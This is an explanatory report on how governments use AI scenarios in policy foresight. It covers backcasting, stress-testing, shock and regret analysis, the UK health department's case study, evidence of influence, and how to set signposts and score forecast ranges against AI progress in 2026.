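People start from the future they want and work backwards because planning forwards from today tends to favour quick gains and current assumptions. Suppose the skills ministry wants software firms to still be hiring beginners in 2030, mainly to check the code that AI agents write. The first graduates would need jobs in summer 2030, so a two-year course would have to start in autumn 2028. Before that, employers would have to agree on what a beginner should be able to check.

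In GO-Science's workshop worksheet, *Backcasting* (2024), participants mark each critical event as wholly, partly or not at all in their control. The ministry controls the course content. It partly controls whether employers take part, because it can pay them to. It has no control over whether agents will still make mistakes that a beginner can catch, and if they don't, the preferred future cannot be achieved. GO-Science counts such a finding as a valid result, though officials may be reluctant to report it to the minister who chose that future.

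More often, the result is a shared vision for 2030 and a roadmap for reaching it. The roadmap assumes that events go roughly as hoped, so the ministry also needs to know how well its plan would work if they don't.

### Stress-testing

A stress test has four steps: introduce the scenarios, introduce the policy options, test each option in each scenario, and compare the results. The running order in GO-Science's *Policy Stress-testing* (2024) takes 2 hours and 25 minutes, including an hour for the testing. Ideally, each scenario has its own group. The group imagines that its scenario has come true and labels each option "robust", "redundant" or "in need of modification". The group cannot change the scenario to make a policy work.

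The facilitator then puts the labels in a table, with a row for each option and a column for each scenario. The department can go ahead with options that work in every scenario and revise or reject those that work in none. It can modify the rest or keep them as contingency plans. For the AI scenarios, the Government Office for Science also asks groups to consider who would gain or lose and which actions recur across several scenarios. The result is a more resilient strategy, with a written record of its assumptions and the points at which it might have to change.

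Groups might label a policy "redundant" because it isn't needed or because it wouldn't help, so they should write down which they mean. For example, a retraining scheme for office clerks might be unnecessary in Augmented Growth, where few clerks lose their jobs, and ineffective in Take-Off, where AI can do the new jobs too.

The Government Office for Science suggests inviting the people who run a policy to test it, but they have reasons to find it robust. The office warns facilitators about such defensiveness and recommends including people from outside the team. It also calls a single workshop "rough and ready" and expects a complex policy to need several. In a workshop with three options to test, each group has only 20 minutes per option.

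### Shocks

The third exercise covers three types of shock. The examples for the skills ministry are invented.

| Type of shock | The office's example | Example for the skills ministry |
|---|---|---|
| A policy that should work fails | Safety checks on AI fail because nobody can test a general system in all its uses | Employers take the subsidy but give trainees no real work |
| A trend that should continue stops | The big technology companies fall behind and don't catch up | The price of coding agents triples |
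| Something unexpected happens | Support for common safety standards becomes universal | A court holds firms liable for AI-written code that no person has checked |

For each shock, officials ask whether it would make some scenarios more likely, how it would change conditions in their sector, and what they could prepare. They end up with a list of weak points and contingency plans.

This exercise is useful for more than disasters because policies fail and trends stop fairly often, though the Government Office for Science presents it as preparation for unlikely events with large effects. Shocks can also be good news. If the court ruling led firms to hire thousands of people to check code, a ministry without spare course places would miss the opportunity.

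### Choosing the option with the least regret

If every option needs modification in some scenario, a table of labels doesn't help much, but the department can give each option a score. In an invented example, a health ministry is considering AI that sorts hospital referral letters. The ministry can wait, run small pilots, or sign a large fixed contract. Its analysts award points for the overall benefit, with no upper limit.

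An option's regret in a given future is how many points it scores below the best option in that future. The table shows each score with the regret in brackets.

| Option | Progress slows | Progress continues | Progress accelerates | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 5 (0) | 2 (6) | 0 (5) | 6 |
| Small pilots | 4 (1) | 6 (2) | 5 (0) | 2 |
| Large fixed contract | 1 (4) | 8 (0) | 3 (2) | 4 |

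If progress slows, for example, waiting scores highest with 5 points and the contract scores 1, so the contract's regret is 4. A ministry that wants to limit its worst mistake picks the pilots, because their largest regret is smaller than that of any other option. The pilots are the best option in only one of the three futures, but they never score more than 2 points below the best.

Changing one score can change which option is best. Suppose hospitals run the pilots well but never expand them, so that pilots score 3 instead of 6 if progress continues. The pilots' largest regret then rises to 5, and the contract becomes the best option because its largest regret is 4. The analysts should therefore spend much more time estimating how likely hospitals are to expand a successful pilot than deciding whether waiting scores 0 or 1 if progress accelerates.

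The result also depends on which options are listed. Suppose someone adds a fourth option, a national system built by the ministry, which scores 11 if progress continues and 0 otherwise. Its largest regret is 5, so the ministry wouldn't choose it. But it raises the best score for continued progress from 8 to 11, which increases the pilots' largest regret to 5 and leaves the contract's at 4. The ministry would now choose the contract over the pilots because of an option it rejects. Anyone who wants a particular result could exploit this, so the team should agree on the options before scoring them.

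The rule also doesn't use probabilities. If slow and accelerated progress are equally likely, the contract has a higher average score than the pilots once the chance of continued progress exceeds about 56 per cent. A ministry that is fairly confident about the pace of AI would ignore useful information if it looked only at regret.

GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* (2025), which contains the first UK scenarios, lists three "low regret" areas for policy: reducing bias, spreading AI skills, and closer international cooperation. The office chose them because they looked helpful in every scenario. Being helpful in every scenario is a weaker standard than low regret, because some other use of the money might help more. For example, the fixed contract scores above zero in all three futures, but its regret reaches 4.

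### How the health department used the scenarios

The Government Office for Science describes only one department's use of the 2026 scenarios in detail, that of the Department of Health and Social Care (DHSC). Two DHSC officials provided the account. DHSC wanted to test its existing strategies, find out where they might fail and identify actions that would work in several futures.

It began by adapting the six critical uncertainties behind the scenarios. It took high AI capability as given, on the grounds that the real question was how the UK health system would deploy and govern advanced AI and benefit from it. It then redefined four of the others:

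- **Access** became whether the system has the infrastructure and skills to use AI at scale, and whom it would depend on.
- **Security** became whether the rules can manage risk without making the UK less competitive.
- **Adoption** became how deeply the system uses AI, and whether this builds British capability or ties it to a supplier.
- **Global cooperation** became whether the UK builds or buys its AI, and how much influence it has over international standards.

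The fifth, labour displacement, isn't on DHSC's list, but workforce effects came up later in the analysis. The new definition of security is very different from the original. The original covered whether AI stays under control and how well attackers can exploit it, which matters a great deal to a hospital with old computers.

DHSC then kept three of the five scenarios (Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off) and extended each further into the future to put the system under more strain. For each scenario, it first considered readiness, value and national control, and competitive position, and then the effects on health care, social care, patients' experience, the workforce and equity.

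Finally, the team interviewed people from the AI industry, clinicians, regulators, academics and officials about whether the scenarios were credible and complete, and what opportunities and risks each might bring. Analysts removed the names from the transcripts, labelled passages by theme and used the results to refine the scenarios. This is a more careful way to use interviews than picking out striking quotations, because it shows which themes many people raised independently. The account doesn't mention interviews with patients or their families, although patients' experience was one of the angles.

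A department with limited time can reasonably drop the two slow scenarios and concentrate on the futures that would put it under the most pressure. Even in the slow scenarios, AI is much better than it was in mid-2026, and the task time horizon grew quickly during that year.

By dropping two scenarios, DHSC lost not only slow progress but also most of the variation in adoption, one of the uncertainties it wanted to study. The three scenarios it kept score 4, 5 and 4 for adoption, while the two it dropped score 1 and 3. Those two, Slow Burn and Open Frontier, are also the only scenarios in which public attitudes keep AI out of some areas of health care. In Open Frontier, hospitals could adapt cheap open-weight models, but criminals generally outpace the defences. Both dropped scenarios include a market correction in 2028, which could leave a hospital with a contract and no supplier.

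Sarma and colleagues think another AI "winter", a long lull in research advances, is plausible. They list a technical plateau, a shortage of computing power, tighter credit, a public backlash and regulation as possible causes. In the invented example of the referral letters, removing the column for slow progress cuts the contract's largest regret from 4 to 2, the same as the pilots'. DHSC could have kept its assumption of high capability and still added a scenario in which patients or doctors refuse to use the AI. That would cover low adoption, but not the risk of paying for progress that doesn't happen.

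### Where other results have gone

The OECD published its four scenarios on 3 February 2026. It says that the paper contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the scientific evidence chaired by Yoshua Bengio. The Australian Department of Industry summarises the review on a web page, *International AI safety report 2026*, and includes the outlook that AI progress could slow, continue or accelerate by 2030. The department also notes that the review makes no specific policy recommendations. The scenarios have clearly informed officials, but these sources don't show that they influenced a decision.

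The people involved also overlap. The OECD thanks the safety report's writing team for its input, and Bengio and an AISI researcher for substantial contributions. Hamish Hobbs, the OECD paper's first-named author, was among the outside experts who advised on or reviewed the 2026 UK scenarios. AISI helped produce those scenarios, which cite the safety report. This overlap is a good way to share expertise, but a minister who finds slow, continued and accelerated progress in all three publications shouldn't count them as three independent judgements.

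In the European Union, researchers produce a regular scan of ethical issues for policymakers. SAEGE (2026) released the third version on 12 October through a collection called "Ethics Advice Mechanism to the European Commission". Its listed topics include technology sovereignty, digitalisation, rural development and mirror life, meaning organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules. AI is not listed separately, though it presumably comes under digitalisation. Eight weeks after the release, it is too early to expect a documented change in Commission policy. Download figures wouldn't show whether the scan had influenced policy either.

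Australia trains its officials in the same methods. APS Reform (2024), a guide for the country's public service, teaches stress-testing and backcasting and includes advice on bias and generative AI. Its effect depends on the departments that adopt these methods.

Canada and Singapore have permanent foresight units, Policy Horizons Canada and the Centre for Strategic Futures. The School of International Futures included both countries in a study of eight national foresight systems for GO-Science. Earlier research had concentrated on particular projects or units, so this study looked for features that help whole governments take a long view. Such a study can show a government how to organise foresight, but finding out whether an AI scan in Ottawa or Singapore changed a policy would require tracing that scan to a particular decision.

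### How good the evidence of influence is

The Government Office for Science says that departments across government have used its AI scenarios and that the scenarios are in regular demand. It may well be right, but it is assessing its own product. Twelve departments and AISI took part in workshops for the 2026 edition, which shows interest but not that any of them changed a policy. The DHSC account ends with a better set of scenarios and doesn't name a policy that changed. Press coverage adds little; Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026), for example, mostly repeats the office's description.

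The office also wants its scenarios to be a shared baseline, but other teams write their own. In the Government Analysis Function's *How AI will reshape government analysis*, the head of a Cabinet Office foresight team suggests three scenarios for how AI might affect government analysts over five years. A separate set of scenarios can suit a narrow question better. But if two departments call their policies "robust" after testing them against different scenarios, the Treasury can't compare the results.

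Better evidence exists for older projects. In 2008, the UK's Foresight programme asked researchers at the London School of Economics to review eight of its projects. Their review, *The impact and value of the Foresight research programme* (Dunleavy, Bastow and Tinkler, 2008), combined 50 interviews with surveys, press searches and counts of references on government and university websites.

| Projects | Impact |
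|---|---|
| Flooding; obesity | Major in most sectors |
| Infectious diseases; brain science and addiction | Major but inconsistent |
| Cognitive systems; transport infrastructure; cyber trust | Moderate in some sectors |
| Electromagnetic spectrum | Low or uncertain |

The flooding project has the clearest record of influencing policy. It helped shape the government's flood strategy, and civil servants said it partly influenced a Treasury decision to raise spending on flood risk to £800 million a year. The obesity project considerably influenced a national strategy and led to a new research observatory with about £780,000 a year in public funding.

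The weaker cases show that claims of influence can easily mislead. A researcher told Dunleavy and colleagues that the Department for Transport had used the infrastructure scenarios in its business planning, but they couldn't find anyone at the department to confirm it. Government websites often cited the project on brain science, but the reviewers found few specific effects in their interviews. The project closest to AI, on cognitive systems, helped to shape later research programmes, but the reviewers found no major effect on government.

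The programme paid for the review, and many interviewees had worked on the projects or with their results. Still, the reviewers rated half of the projects moderate or lower, which makes their praise for the other half more believable.

Harper (2013), in *Impact of technology foresight*, looked for evaluations of national foresight programmes in several countries and found only a few, which gave limited evidence of effects on policy. Some effects, such as new contacts between people, appear during the exercise. The final effects come years later, when many other policies have also had time to act, so their causes are hard to identify. Harper concludes that the evaluations give some support to using foresight to set priorities, build agreement and make decisions more robust. This evidence concerns innovation policy, not AI.

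The Government Office for Science accepts that a horizon scanning exercise's influence is hard to prove afterwards, partly because one benefit is avoiding bad ideas. It recommends involving decision-makers throughout instead of handing them a report at the end. That probably makes influence more likely, but it also makes it harder to trace, because decision-makers' own views mix with the results of the exercise.

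Before a stress test, the team could write down the decision, the option it currently favours and how confident it is. Afterwards, it could write down the same things again, with the reason for any change. This would show whether the exercise made any difference, though it wouldn't prove that the new choice was better. GO-Science already considers whether a proposed project could inform a "significant, identifiable policy outcome", according to its *Foresight projects*. If it published that intended outcome at the start, outsiders could later check what happened.

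### The cost of delay

GO-Science's first scenario report is dated January 2024 but wasn't made public until April 2025, 17 months after the summit it was meant for. In 17 months, the task time horizon grows more than fivefold at METR's long-run pace and about 46-fold at the faster pace GO-Science cites. GO-Science had warned in the report that parts of it might soon be out of date.

The delay probably affected departments less than outsiders, because officials can see work before publication. DHSC's case study appeared in the same document as the 2026 scenarios and used a scenario that was new to that edition, so the department must have worked from a draft. The office also hoped that businesses and local authorities would use the first set, but they had to wait for it to be published.

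After an inquiry into government horizon scanning in the years following the Day review, the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee called for more outsiders to be involved in challenging the work. Science Policy UK's *Inquiry on Government Horizon Scanning* summarises the committee's findings, including a split between the Cabinet Office's team and the older Foresight unit. Outsiders can't challenge scenarios they haven't seen. A government may have good reasons to withhold a scenario about, say, a weakness in its defences, but it could still publish the others, marked as drafts.

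The 2026 edition came out faster, appearing on 15 June with a measurement from February. Even so, its readers soon changed. By July, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) was offering advice to the Burnham government and a newly expanded Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. The scenarios leave out UK policy, so new ministers can use them as they are. But officials who had planned to use them in the spring may now have different jobs or priorities.

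Timing seems to matter more than polish. The flooding and obesity projects both finished just before the government published major strategies on those subjects, and Harper lists delivery in time for the policy cycle among the conditions for useful foresight. A government can't always predict when it will need a view on AI, so it has reason to keep one ready. Think Digital Partners' *UK urged to broaden AI strategy beyond scaling race* (2026) reports that the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security, a UK research centre, proposed a permanent multidisciplinary team to assess AI developments. With up-to-date scenarios from such a team, a department could run a stress test in an afternoon in the week before a decision.

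## Tracking change and checking earlier ranges against events

To keep its scenarios up to date, a team needs to know which events should change them. The Government Office for Science asks readers of its AI scenarios how they would know which future they were moving towards, and what they would need to measure. A team can answer by choosing signposts in advance, which are observable events or measurements that show which trajectory is unfolding.

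### Writing a signpost

A signpost needs a measure, a threshold, a date and the trajectory it favours. "Agents get much better at programming" has none of these. The skills ministry could instead write that a METR 50 per cent time horizon above 160 hours by the end of June 2027 would favour continued or accelerating progress over slowing progress. People who disagree with the ministry about AI could still agree on whether the time horizon had passed 160 hours by then.

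Choosing the trajectory takes the most thought. Developers will probably release models with record test scores whether progress slows or continues, so the ministry can learn very little from a new record. It needs results that are likely in one trajectory and unlikely in another.

A good way to test a scenario is to check its assumptions. The Government Office for Science's scenarios with high adoption and heavy job losses assume some combination of conditions that it calls highly uncertain, including that AI becomes much cheaper than a person doing the same job, that the UK keeps its access to the leading models, and that organisations manage to change how they work. If an agent's finished software still costs more than a junior programmer's at the end of 2028, the ministry should doubt those scenarios, even if agents do well on tests.

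Some thresholds in the scenarios are nearly ready to use. In Augmented Growth, around half of businesses have adopted AI, while in Slow Burn only a small proportion have integrated it successfully. But "adopted" could describe a firm where one employee uses a chatbot, so the ministry would first have to choose a survey and a question to measure adoption.

### A signpost for automated AI research

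The three UK trajectories differ in how AI affects AI research. If progress slows, AI speeds up the research without fully automating it. If progress continues, AI automates a large proportion of it, but with diminishing returns as compute and good data run short. If progress takes off, automated research leads to rapid rounds of self-improvement. A high share of research done by AI fits both of the faster trajectories, so the ministry must also track the pace of progress to tell them apart.

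In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People supervised the work, and the estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code.

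These reports measure different things, so their findings don't necessarily conflict. Anthropic estimated who led the work, while Google DeepMind used an internal index of its models' capabilities, which had risen at a steady rate. Google DeepMind also reported that about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The other 12 per cent is not directly comparable with Anthropic's 26 per cent, because a job that Claude led under an engineer's supervision might well fall into Google DeepMind's 88 per cent. Research also includes much besides code changes, such as deciding which experiment to run.

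Both reports can be true at once. Suppose AI takes over a share *s* of the work, measured by the time people used to spend on it, and does it *k* times as fast, while the rest takes as long as before. The whole process then runs faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − *s* + *s*/*k*).

If AI does 26 per cent of the research work (*s*) and works twice as fast as people, research speeds up by 15 per cent. Even if AI did its share instantly, the gain would be only 35 per cent. Researchers also have to wait for computers to finish their experiments, so the real gain could be too small to notice.

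The formula also helps with the threshold. CFG counted AI research as automated once agents made the whole process three times as fast. AI would have to take over at least two-thirds of the work to achieve that, or about 74 per cent if it were ten times as fast as people. The ministry could therefore set its threshold at 75 per cent and its date at the end of 2027, and read the result from this table:

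| | Capability index rises at its 2026 rate | Index rises at least twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| **AI leads under 75% of research** | Slowing or continued progress | Look for another cause |
| **AI leads 75% or more** | Continued progress | Accelerating progress |

"Another cause" is a real possibility. For example, Google DeepMind credited an above-trend score for its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and investment in its organisation. Both figures should come from one company that used the same method for each. If no company publishes both, the ministry could ask AISI to request them.

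A ministry also has to fix its measure in advance because companies' accounts change. In an interview that The News International reported on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at Google DeepMind, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains. A ministry that relied on executives' remarks would have reversed its view within weeks, while one that had chosen the index would wait for the next reading.

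### How the 2023 range held up

The UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*, from October 2023, describes AI one ability at a time, which makes it fairly easy to check. The table compares it with the Government Office for Science's June 2026 account. For mathematics and AI research, the last column instead uses results from later in 2026.

| Ability | October 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
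| Mathematics | Solves some complex problems, fails at some very simple ones | Has proved famous conjectures |
| Agents | AutoGPT, an early agent, often gets stuck in a loop | Complete 12-hour software tasks about half the time |
| Memory | Most models can't look up recent information, and long prompts reduce accuracy | Can draw on past conversations but still can't learn continually from use |
| Robotics | Trouble with delays and changing surroundings | More general robots, still limited by hardware and data |
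| AI research | Self-improvement is a possible future ability | Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's research work |

The biggest changes are in mathematics, agents and AI research, and the smallest are probably in robotics and lasting memory. A single verdict, such as "progress was faster than expected", would have hidden these differences.

The UK government reported in 2023 that some people expected models to handle more types of data, adapt to individual users, work in languages with little training data and "solve more complex mathematics". Most of this has happened, though the OECD notes that AI still reasons much worse in languages with little data. But these expectations had no thresholds, so the one about mathematics would have been as correct if models had only moved from school algebra to university algebra as it is now that AI has proved the Riemann hypothesis.

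The more specific statements are more informative because some of them turned out to be wrong. In 2023 the UK government cited an estimate that demand for high-quality language data would exceed supply by 2026. The Government Office for Science now writes that public text may run out before 2030. The 2023 paper also suggested that Amazon and Apple might become frontier developers within 18 months. The office's 2026 list of leading developers includes neither, but it does include xAI and three Chinese companies. The 2023 list had no Chinese companies.

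The UK government also listed four things that could hold back developers' approach of building ever larger models: a shortage of compute, a shortage of data, slow adoption, or a plateau in the gains from size. By 2025, there were signs that larger models were improving less than developers had hoped. A ministry that used the gains from size as its only signpost might have announced a slowdown just as reasoning models were becoming dominant. It should have tracked what AI could do as well as the gains from one way of improving it.

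### The first UK scenarios

GO-Science set the low end of AI capability for 2030 at systems limited to "call and response" under human oversight. Agents had passed that level by February 2026, about four years early. At the high end, the most advanced system in the scenario Advanced AI on a Knife Edge can work on one task for days or weeks. By spring 2026 there were early signs that AI could complete software tasks that take a person weeks. But the system in the scenario can do almost any cognitive task, so AI has reached only a small part of the high end.

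GO-Science also suggested turning points in 2025 that would lead to each scenario. It didn't offer them as predictions, but they work as signposts.

- **AI Disappoints** begins with an "AI bust" as investors leave. Outside funding for AI companies actually rose by over 200 per cent in 2025.
- In **AI Disrupts the Workforce**, a shortage of data centres pushes developers towards narrow systems. They continued to build general ones.
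- In **AI 'Wild West'**, authoritarian states begin to sell cheap, capable AI around the world. This is close to what happened. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model trained at a fraction of its Western competitors' costs, and China has since taken the lead in open-weight models.
- **Advanced AI on a Knife Edge** needs "a major architectural breakthrough". Reasoning models had much the same effect, but they came from a new way of training, so two honest people could score this differently.

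Parts of several scenarios came true, but no scenario did as a whole, as GO-Science had told readers to expect. Even the AI Disappoints scenario was partly right. AI became far more capable than it described, but the struggle it described for companies trying to use AI fits a country where only about one firm in four used AI in 2026.

### What the UK office revised

In the 2026 edition, the AI Disappoints scenario became Slow Burn. The Government Office for Science now thinks AI is unlikely to disappoint conclusively, because developers could find new uses for existing systems even without large gains in ability. It also cut the scenario's adoption score from 2 to 1, to show the lowest level it considers plausible for 2030.

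The capability scale changed too, and its lowest score now means AI substantially better than that of mid-2026. AI 'Wild West' scored 3 for capability in the first edition, while its successor, Open Frontier, scores 1 despite having much stronger AI. The AI in 'Wild West' could make long, convincing videos and clone voices, whereas the AI in Open Frontier writes nearly all code and outperforms experts at cybersecurity. Anyone who compared only the scores would conclude that the office had become more pessimistic about AI progress. A team that resets its scale should therefore rescore the old scenarios on the new one.

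Raising the lowest score in the UK range was reasonable, but the range no longer covers a stall in AI progress. If AI stopped improving tomorrow, it would be below that score in 2030.

At the other end, the office moved an extreme case into the main range. The first edition treated an "intelligence explosion", in which AI repeatedly improves itself until it surpasses everyone at everything, as a wildcard that GO-Science considered possible but unlikely by 2030. In Take-Off, automated research causes rapid repeated improvement, although the AI doesn't surpass people at quite everything. This scenario's predecessor had a safety score of 4, which the office cut to 1. The new set therefore has no scenario in which AI of the highest capability is also reasonably secure, so a department that wants to plan for one has to write its own.

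The date of the market crash also moved, from 2025 in AI Disappoints to 2028 in Slow Burn and Open Frontier. A crash in 2028 is plausible, but a scenario can never be proved wrong if the event it depends on keeps being postponed. The office could have recorded the 2025 date as a miss.

### The 2026 ranges against the autumn's results

The OECD has published the task lengths it expects AI to handle in mid-2030 for several abilities, and a team can use these as signposts. For every ability except driving, the figure is the time a skilled person would need for a task that AI completes in more than half of attempts. For driving, it is how long AI can drive without human intervention. A day in these figures means 24 hours.

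| Ability | Stalls | Slows | Continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 4 hours | 2 days | 24 days |
| Hard mathematics problems | 3 hours | 17 days | over a month |
| Using a computer | 3 minutes | 3 hours | over a month |
| Using websites | 4 minutes | 1 hour | 14 days |
| Simulated robot arm | 3 minutes | 1 hour | 2 days |
| Driving | 3 hours | 10 hours | 1 day |

The OECD's row for scientific questions needs correcting first, because it gives "over a month" if progress slows and "1 month" if it continues. This implies that AI would be more capable if progress slowed.

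In software, AI is already far past the OECD's figure for a stall in progress. METR's November estimate of about 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra is close to the two days the OECD gave for mid-2030 if progress slows.

A team can also check the path without waiting for 2030. Starting from GPT-5's 137 minutes in August 2025, with a first doubling of seven months, the OECD's rules imply these horizons for November 2026:

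| Stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6 hours | 8 hours | 10 hours | 11 hours | about 40 hours |

AI was ahead of all four paths. METR's estimates are very uncertain for tasks this long, so one estimate would not be enough to reject the paths. But the 12-hour estimate for February was also above all four, which were still below five hours at that point. The OECD probably started its paths with too long a doubling time.

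Mathematics is a clearer case. In the OECD's stall scenario, the AI of 2030 manages some university-level mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as the company reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, produced with Claude's help, followed in November. One variant of the stall scenario, AI as a Narrow Tool, comes closer to these events. In it, systems improve at coding and proving theorems but can't apply these skills elsewhere.

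Results on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 count against that variant too, because the test puts AI in unfamiliar environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and frontier models scored under 1 per cent. Eight months later, in November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent with a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). It scored 70.3 per cent on the standard set-up.

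These results rule out a stall at the level of late-2025 AI, but not one that begins in 2027, so a team should keep the stall as a possible path and raise its level to that of the best AI of late 2026.

The UK's slow trajectory has a similar problem. In 2030 its AI is still "limited at producing novel insights" and can't drive scientific breakthroughs on its own. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis surely contains a novel insight, so for mathematics the trajectory was out of date within five months of publication. Mathematics may be easier for AI than fields where success is a matter of judgement, because a computer can check a proof, but the office didn't make an exception for it in the slow trajectory. Its list of fields in which AI outperforms experts includes mathematics only if progress continues. If progress slows, the list has software, cybersecurity and optimisation.

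It may still be right about other abilities. Neither the proofs nor ARC-AGI-3 shows whether a robot can clear a table in a strange kitchen, or whether an agent can negotiate a contract or remember what a colleague taught it a month earlier. The ministry should leave the physical and social ends of the range unchanged until there is evidence about them. For robotics, it could use the boundary between the UK's slow and middle trajectories. In the slow one, robots do repetitive tasks in controlled places such as factories, and in the middle one they do some tasks around people in changing conditions. A suitable signpost might be a robot that, by the end of 2028, completes 95 per cent of a fixed set of chores in 20 homes it has never entered. A good score in simulation wouldn't count, because the OECD warns that robots may struggle to transfer skills learned there to the real world.

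The results also don't directly measure adoption or jobs, so an AI proving a theorem is not enough on its own to justify a department raising its unemployment estimate.

### Scoring a range fairly

A forecast range can be too wide for any outcome to prove it wrong. In 2023, among the experts the UK government consulted, estimates of when the first artificial general intelligence would arrive ranged from 2025 to 2070 to never. No outcome after 2024 could refute that range, and it gives planners almost no help.

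A fair score penalises both width and misses. Statisticians use the interval score, for which the forecaster has to say how often the range should contain the result. For a range meant to be right 80 per cent of the time,

score = width + 10 × distance by which the result falls outside,

and lower is better. For task lengths, it makes sense to measure both in doublings. In an invented example, one forecaster gives a range of 8 to 128 hours, which is four doublings wide, and another gives 16 to 32 hours, which is one.

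| Result | Wide range | Narrow range |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 4 | 1 |
| 40 hours | 4 | 4.2 |
| 64 hours | 4 | 11 |

The narrow range scores much better than the wider one when the result falls inside it, about the same after a near miss, and much worse after a large miss. Nobody can score the UK and OECD ranges this way, because neither body said how likely the result was to fall inside its range.

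Scored ranges should be judged together, because a good 80 per cent range misses one time in five and a single miss proves little. If ten such ranges were independent, five or more misses would occur only about 3 per cent of the time and would be good evidence of overconfidence. But ranges for different AI abilities aren't independent. One new training method can push results outside the ranges for coding, mathematics and computer use together, and a team should count that as closer to one miss than three.

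A set of scenarios is even harder to score, because only one version of 2030 will happen. If it resembles Augmented Growth, that won't show that the office understood AI or that the other four scenarios were poor. It is more useful to check whether a department faced anything important to its plans that none of the scenarios had prepared it for.

### What the track records show

Hit rates for horizon scans depend heavily on what counts as a hit. The first conservation scan's hit rate is 33 per cent if only topics that clearly grew in importance count, and 73 per cent if topics that developed moderately also count. Both figures measure precision but not recall (the share of important developments that the scan identified), so a panel could raise its hit rate by choosing only safe topics.

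Numerical forecasts are easier to judge. Cotra's January forecast of a 24-hour time horizon was about three-quarters of a doubling below November's figure of 40 hours, while the long-run trend was just over one doubling below it. Cotra underestimated progress but came closer than the simplest alternative, extrapolating the long-run trend. Comparing a forecast with that alternative is a fairer test than asking whether it was exactly right.

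Cotra's one-in-five chance of a horizon above 40 hours is much harder to score. The Brier score, a common measure for yes-or-no forecasts, squares the gap between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50 per cent gives 0.25. Cotra would get 0.04 if the final figure were 39 hours and 0.64 if it were 41. METR can't measure horizons nearly that precisely, so the score would mostly reflect measurement error. A team should set its thresholds far enough apart that measurement error can't decide the result.

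### When to update or discard a range

1. **Update one ability** when a result passes the end of its range and a second test or set-up confirms it. Leave the other abilities alone unless the result bears on them too.
2. **Re-estimate the pace** when two readings in a row fall outside every path, as with the OECD's software figures, even if the range for 2030 could still turn out right.
3. **Rebuild the whole range** when abilities that depend on different advances, such as mathematics and robotics, pass the same end.
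4. **Discard a scenario** when the condition it depends on has failed and can't recover by the end of the foresight period. If only a detail has failed, correct the detail.
5. **Replace a signpost** when its test becomes saturated or its source stops publishing. The loss of a measure is no evidence that progress has stopped.

Each time the team changes a range, it should keep the old version, with the date and the reason for the change. It should record a postponed event as a miss. Small corrections can wait for the quarterly review, but the team should tell decision-makers straight away about any change that could reverse their decision, even if the new range is still rough.
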